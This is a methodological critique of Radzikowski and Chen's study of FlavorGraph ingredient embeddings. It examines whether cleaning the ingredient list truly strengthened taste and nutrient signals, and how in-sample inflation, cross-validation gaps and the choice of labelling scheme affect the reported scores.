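### Did cleaning the data strengthen the signal?

Radzikowski and Chen also argue that cleaning the ingredient list strengthened most of the signals, and that poor data is the main obstacle to finding them. Their evidence is that in-sample scores are higher for the 1,032 cleaned ingredients than for the raw list, which has 4,804 or 6,653 entries depending on the analysis.

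Because the smaller set's scores are inflated more, they would tend to be higher even if cleaning had achieved nothing. Chilli heat has the largest reported gain in correlation, from 0.522 to 0.757. If the raw list has 285 spicy entries, five times as many as the cleaned list, and the effective dimension is 50, meaningless labels would score 0.36 on the raw list and 0.66 on the cleaned one. This difference of 0.30 is larger than the reported gain of 0.235.

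A stricter test is to compare the held-out scores of the cleaned ingredients with the in-sample scores of the raw list. This favours the raw list, whose scores are still somewhat inflated. Bitterness and sourness no longer show a gain, since both have a held-out d of 0.58, below their raw in-sample values of 0.64 and 0.62. Chilli heat, viscosity and degree of processing also fall below their raw scores, and sweetness scores about the same on both.

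The other 13 properties still score higher after cleaning. For example, fattiness has a held-out d of 0.83, compared with 0.48 in-sample on the raw list, and protein has a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.304. Differences in inflation can't explain these gains, so the claim is probably right for many properties, but the published gains are too large.

The gains are harder to interpret because cleaning changed the test as well as the embeddings. It removed the bleach and the foil, and it reduced beef from 138 votes to one. The higher scores could come from an easier set of items, less noise in the averaged embeddings, or better directions. Radzikowski and Chen note that cleaning adds no signal to FlavorGraph and only makes the existing signal easier to detect.

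A fair test would need held-out scores for the raw list too, with all the entries for one ingredient in the same fold. This may seem unnecessary for beef, because the average cosine between two kinds of beef is 0.29, barely above the 0.28 for random pairs. But small similarities add up. In ten random folds, a held-out beef entry has about 123 relatives in the training set. If each is only 0.01 more similar to it than a random entry would be, together they help it about as much as including the entry itself would. (The published cosines are rounded, so the true excess could be close to zero or twice as large.)

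The comparison should also test both lists on the same held-out ingredients. This is possible because the projection of an average embedding is the average of the separate projections, so a researcher can build one direction from raw training entries and another from cleaned ones, then score both on the same set. Scoring both directions on cleaned ingredients would show whether cleaning improves the direction. Scoring one direction on single raw entries and then on averaged ones would show how much averaging helps. Training sets of equal size would remove the effect of size. Radzikowski and Chen did match sizes in their cuisine analysis, where 43% of neighbours shared a cuisine after cleaning, compared with 22% in raw samples cut to the same number of ingredients.

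### Choices that cross-validation did not cover

Radzikowski and Chen first graded sourness and bitterness on five levels. When the correlations were near zero, they asked the language model a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this ingredient notably bitter?", and reported the separation between the yes and no groups. They then did the same for five of the six textures. The choice of measure affects how strong a result looks. Hardness has the highest in-sample d in the study, 1.26, but the discussion section gives its correlation as only 0.23.

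Trying two labelling schemes is a form of selection, but with this many ingredients, two attempts can't produce a held-out d of 0.58 by chance. Radzikowski and Chen's conclusion that the embeddings represent sourness and bitterness in a non-linear way is more doubtful. The five-level test could also have failed because so few ingredients are graded "very high" that the direction was mostly noise. They could check this by correlating the five-level grades with held-out projections onto the yes-or-no direction. A clear correlation would mean that the embeddings contain a gradient and that the direction between the original poles didn't capture it.

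The angles between taste directions have no held-out version. Umami and saltiness have a cosine of 0.60, sweetness and umami −0.45, and sweetness and sourness 0.40. Radzikowski and Chen built all five directions from the same 1,032 ingredients, so the directions share noise, which pulls each cosine towards the correlation between the labels. Soy sauce and miso, for example, are both high in salt and umami. This effect could still be large even though the umami and saltiness scores shrink little, because shrinkage can be small when the poles are noisy, as explained above. The finding that umami's correlation drops from 0.50 to 0.15 after allowing for the other four tastes also relies on in-sample projections.

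In the description of the cross-validation, each training set gets new boundaries for the nutrient thirds, but it is unclear whether this also applies to heat and latitude. It probably makes little difference. For heat, keeping the old boundaries would misplace about one ingredient in a pole of 17. Latitude has only seven climate zones, so removing a tenth of the ingredients will usually leave the boundary at the same zone.

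### Laboratory measurements as labels

The strongest part of the study is its use of laboratory measurements. These avoid the risk, which Radzikowski and Chen acknowledge, that the labels and the embeddings share the same mistakes about food. A language model helped match some ingredient names to database entries, but it did not supply the protein or fat values. The held-out correlations of 0.34 to 0.42 for nutrients are therefore better evidence about food itself than the slightly higher score for umami.

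They also compared the taste directions with chemistry. Projections onto the sweetness direction correlated at 0.41 with measured sugar, those for saltiness at 0.29 with sodium, and those for umami at 0.24 with glutamic acid, which gives food much of its savoury taste. These correlations are still partly in-sample, because a very sweet food shifts its own projection towards the sweet end, and very sweet foods usually contain a lot of sugar. Cross-validating these comparisons would be easy, because the held-out projections already exist.

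Another check was whether FlavorGraph had learned from the substances in question. Its network contains no sodium, water or common sugars, so it must have learned sweetness and saltiness mainly from recipes. It does contain 35 fatty acids. The in-sample correlation for fat was 0.51 among ingredients with direct links to flavour compounds and 0.40 among the others, so most of the correlation doesn't depend on those links.

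Radzikowski and Chen also deserve credit for disclosing the inflation. In the second *Epicure* paper, which covers 1,790 ingredients, their main results are scores from repeated five-fold cross-validation. Across eight nutrients, the average held-out correlation is 0.41, 0.45 or 0.49, depending on the embeddings. They now report held-out scores for cuisine too. The paper still repeats the claim that cleaning the original list strengthened most of its signals, but it gives no held-out scores for the raw list.
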